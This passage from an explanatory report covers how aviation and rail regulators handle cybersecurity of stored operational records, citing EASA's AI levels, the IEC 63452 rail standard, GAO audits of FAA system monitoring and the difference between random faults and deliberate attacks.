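In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) divides AI into four levels. They range from automated information gathering with no link to decisions (level 0) to operation with little or no human involvement (level 3). Most decision-support tools would fall into level 1, in which AI helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide.

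EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", because people can trust a tool too much or too little. It suggests that regulators ask how developers protected their data, whether the human's role is realistic in abnormal conditions, and how the organisation will detect cyber threats after the tool enters service.

The paper also proposes a test for when AI tools that approved aviation organisations use need formal qualification. A tool may not need it if somebody fully and independently verifies the output. If staff rely on the output for a safety-related task without such a check, the tool should go through qualification in proportion to the risk.

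This is a good test for false data if "independently" applies to the data as well as the person, but the paper does not specify whether it does. If regulators accepted a check against the same altered record, the tools most exposed to false records could avoid qualification.

### The rail cybersecurity standard

Railways have no equivalent of Part-IS, but IEC 63452, an international standard for railway cybersecurity, is close to completion. It adapts IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems. *Railway applications* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, describes the aim of IEC 63452 as ensuring that deliberate attacks cannot reduce a railway's reliability, availability, maintainability or safety.

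The standard covers trains and fixed installations on main lines, freight lines, metros and tramways, according to IEC's *Railway applications* (2025). That scope seems broad enough to include dispatching systems and the records they use. But compliance with a standard is usually voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it.

The standard is also late. Benoliel (2023), of the train manufacturer Alstom, presented a timetable that scheduled its publication for July 2025. The draft was still open for public comment in Germany in the summer of 2026, and IEC's *Railway applications* (2025) lists 15 February 2027 as the publication date for the European version. Meanwhile, railways can use TS 50701, the 2021 European technical specification on which the standard builds.

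### What US audits have found

In the United States, the FAA secures its own air traffic systems and regulates the cybersecurity of aircraft, while TSA oversees the security programmes of airports and airlines. TSA defines critical systems to include any computer system or business support service whose compromise could disrupt operations. That would cover many stored records, including some whose corruption would cause only delays. However, TSA exempts resources that contribute to an aircraft's airworthiness from one of its main emergency measures, so it may be harder to determine who is responsible for maintenance records.

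TSA security directives issued since 2021 require higher-risk railway operators to report incidents and prepare response plans. US lawmakers have asked whether SMART falls under the federal rules for "high-impact" AI, but the FAA has not published an answer.

GAO's July report shows that the FAA has not fully carried out its own security policies. A 2024 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that 62 of 85 air traffic systems lacked near real-time security monitoring. By June 2026, the FAA reported that 20 of the 62 had it, seven no longer needed it or could not use it, and 35 still needed it. An intruder who changed data on one of those 35 could go unnoticed for longer.

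GAO also examined eight FAA systems and found that only one had a current security assessment. Two were operating without ever having had the required initial authorisation. The sample was small, and auditors deliberately included two systems that the FAA had classed as unsustainable, so the findings do not give an agency-wide failure rate, but they do show that having a sound written procedure does not ensure that it is followed.

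The most relevant finding for stored data concerns privileged users, such as administrators, who have more power than ordinary staff to change a system. An earlier audit found that the FAA did not log these users' actions on three systems. The FAA replied in a memo that the missing controls posed a low risk, that the systems could not support them, and that other protections were in place. The FAA may be right, but without a log it would be much harder to find out what a dishonest administrator had changed, or when.

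GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a separate report with the same main title, followed on 21 September. It concerns radio signals and messages between aircraft and the ground, so it is not evidence about the security of stored records. It found that the FAA had identified spoofing and jamming as threats but had not finished assessing the risks or how to reduce them. The text-messaging systems that pilots and air traffic staff use also have weak authentication, so an attacker could send a false cancellation of a flight's clearance, which might cause a delay or a safety problem.

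GAO made nine recommendations, and the Department of Transportation accepted all of them. GAO's later summary, *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026), describes satellite-navigation spoofing near Dallas in 2022 that led to more than 230 departure delays. According to GAO, the FAA lacks the tools to detect such interference as it happens and can investigate only after someone reports it. FAA officials cited budget constraints.

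The two GAO reports examine the computers that hold aviation data and the radio links that carry it. Neither report's published findings include a test of whether the FAA could detect a believable false value in a database or restore the correct one.

### Random faults and deliberate attacks

Safety approval and security rules start from different assumptions. Safety engineers often estimate how frequently components will fail and add independent backups. Suppose each of two computers gives a wrong take-off speed once in 10,000 flights. If their faults are independent, both will be wrong together once in 100 million flights. But if an attacker changes the database both computers use, they will both be wrong on the same flight. The chance of a double failure is then the chance of an attack, which engineers cannot estimate from failure statistics.

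Critics of safety approval can therefore argue that a system with an excellent failure rate can pass and still have no protection against one dishonest employee. Security rules are based on the assumption that such a person exists. But under Part-IS, organisations consider how likely an attack is, and they have no known history of quiet attacks on transport records to judge from. An organisation could rate the risk as low for that reason alone and do little about it.

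Regulators have responded mainly by linking security and safety assessments. Under Part-IS, organisations judge security risks by their consequences for safety and may manage both within one system. Some companies that support air traffic control without directing aircraft, such as weather services, assess only how an attack would affect their own service, and the air traffic provider judges the danger to aircraft. This makes sense because the provider knows the traffic, but it could leave a gap if the supplier does not recognise that its data could be false as well as missing.

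Railway standards are also linking security to safety. According to BSI, the British standards body, IEC 63452 includes guidance on coordinating security work with the established railway safety process. The standard sets no requirements for the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. iTeh's *Railway Infrastructure and Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition of a safety standard for railway signalling now refers explicitly to cybersecurity and includes basic requirements where security and safety functions meet.

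Railways have a practical reason to keep security updates partly separate from the safety case. Security staff may need to fix a weakness within days, while a change to safety-critical software can require months of testing. If every security update reopened the whole safety case, railways might leave known weaknesses in place for longer. But if the safety case leaves out security altogether, it can still rely on a speed-restriction database that an intruder can edit.

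Under a rule the FAA proposed in August 2024, manufacturers seeking safety approval would have to protect airliners, engines and propellers against intentional, unauthorised electronic interference that could create a safety hazard. The FAA already imposes similar conditions on individual aircraft designs. GAO judged that these conditions and the proposed rule together match the main federal and industry practices for reducing cybersecurity risk. However, the rule would not set requirements for the flight-plan, staffing and capacity records used by a tool such as SMART.
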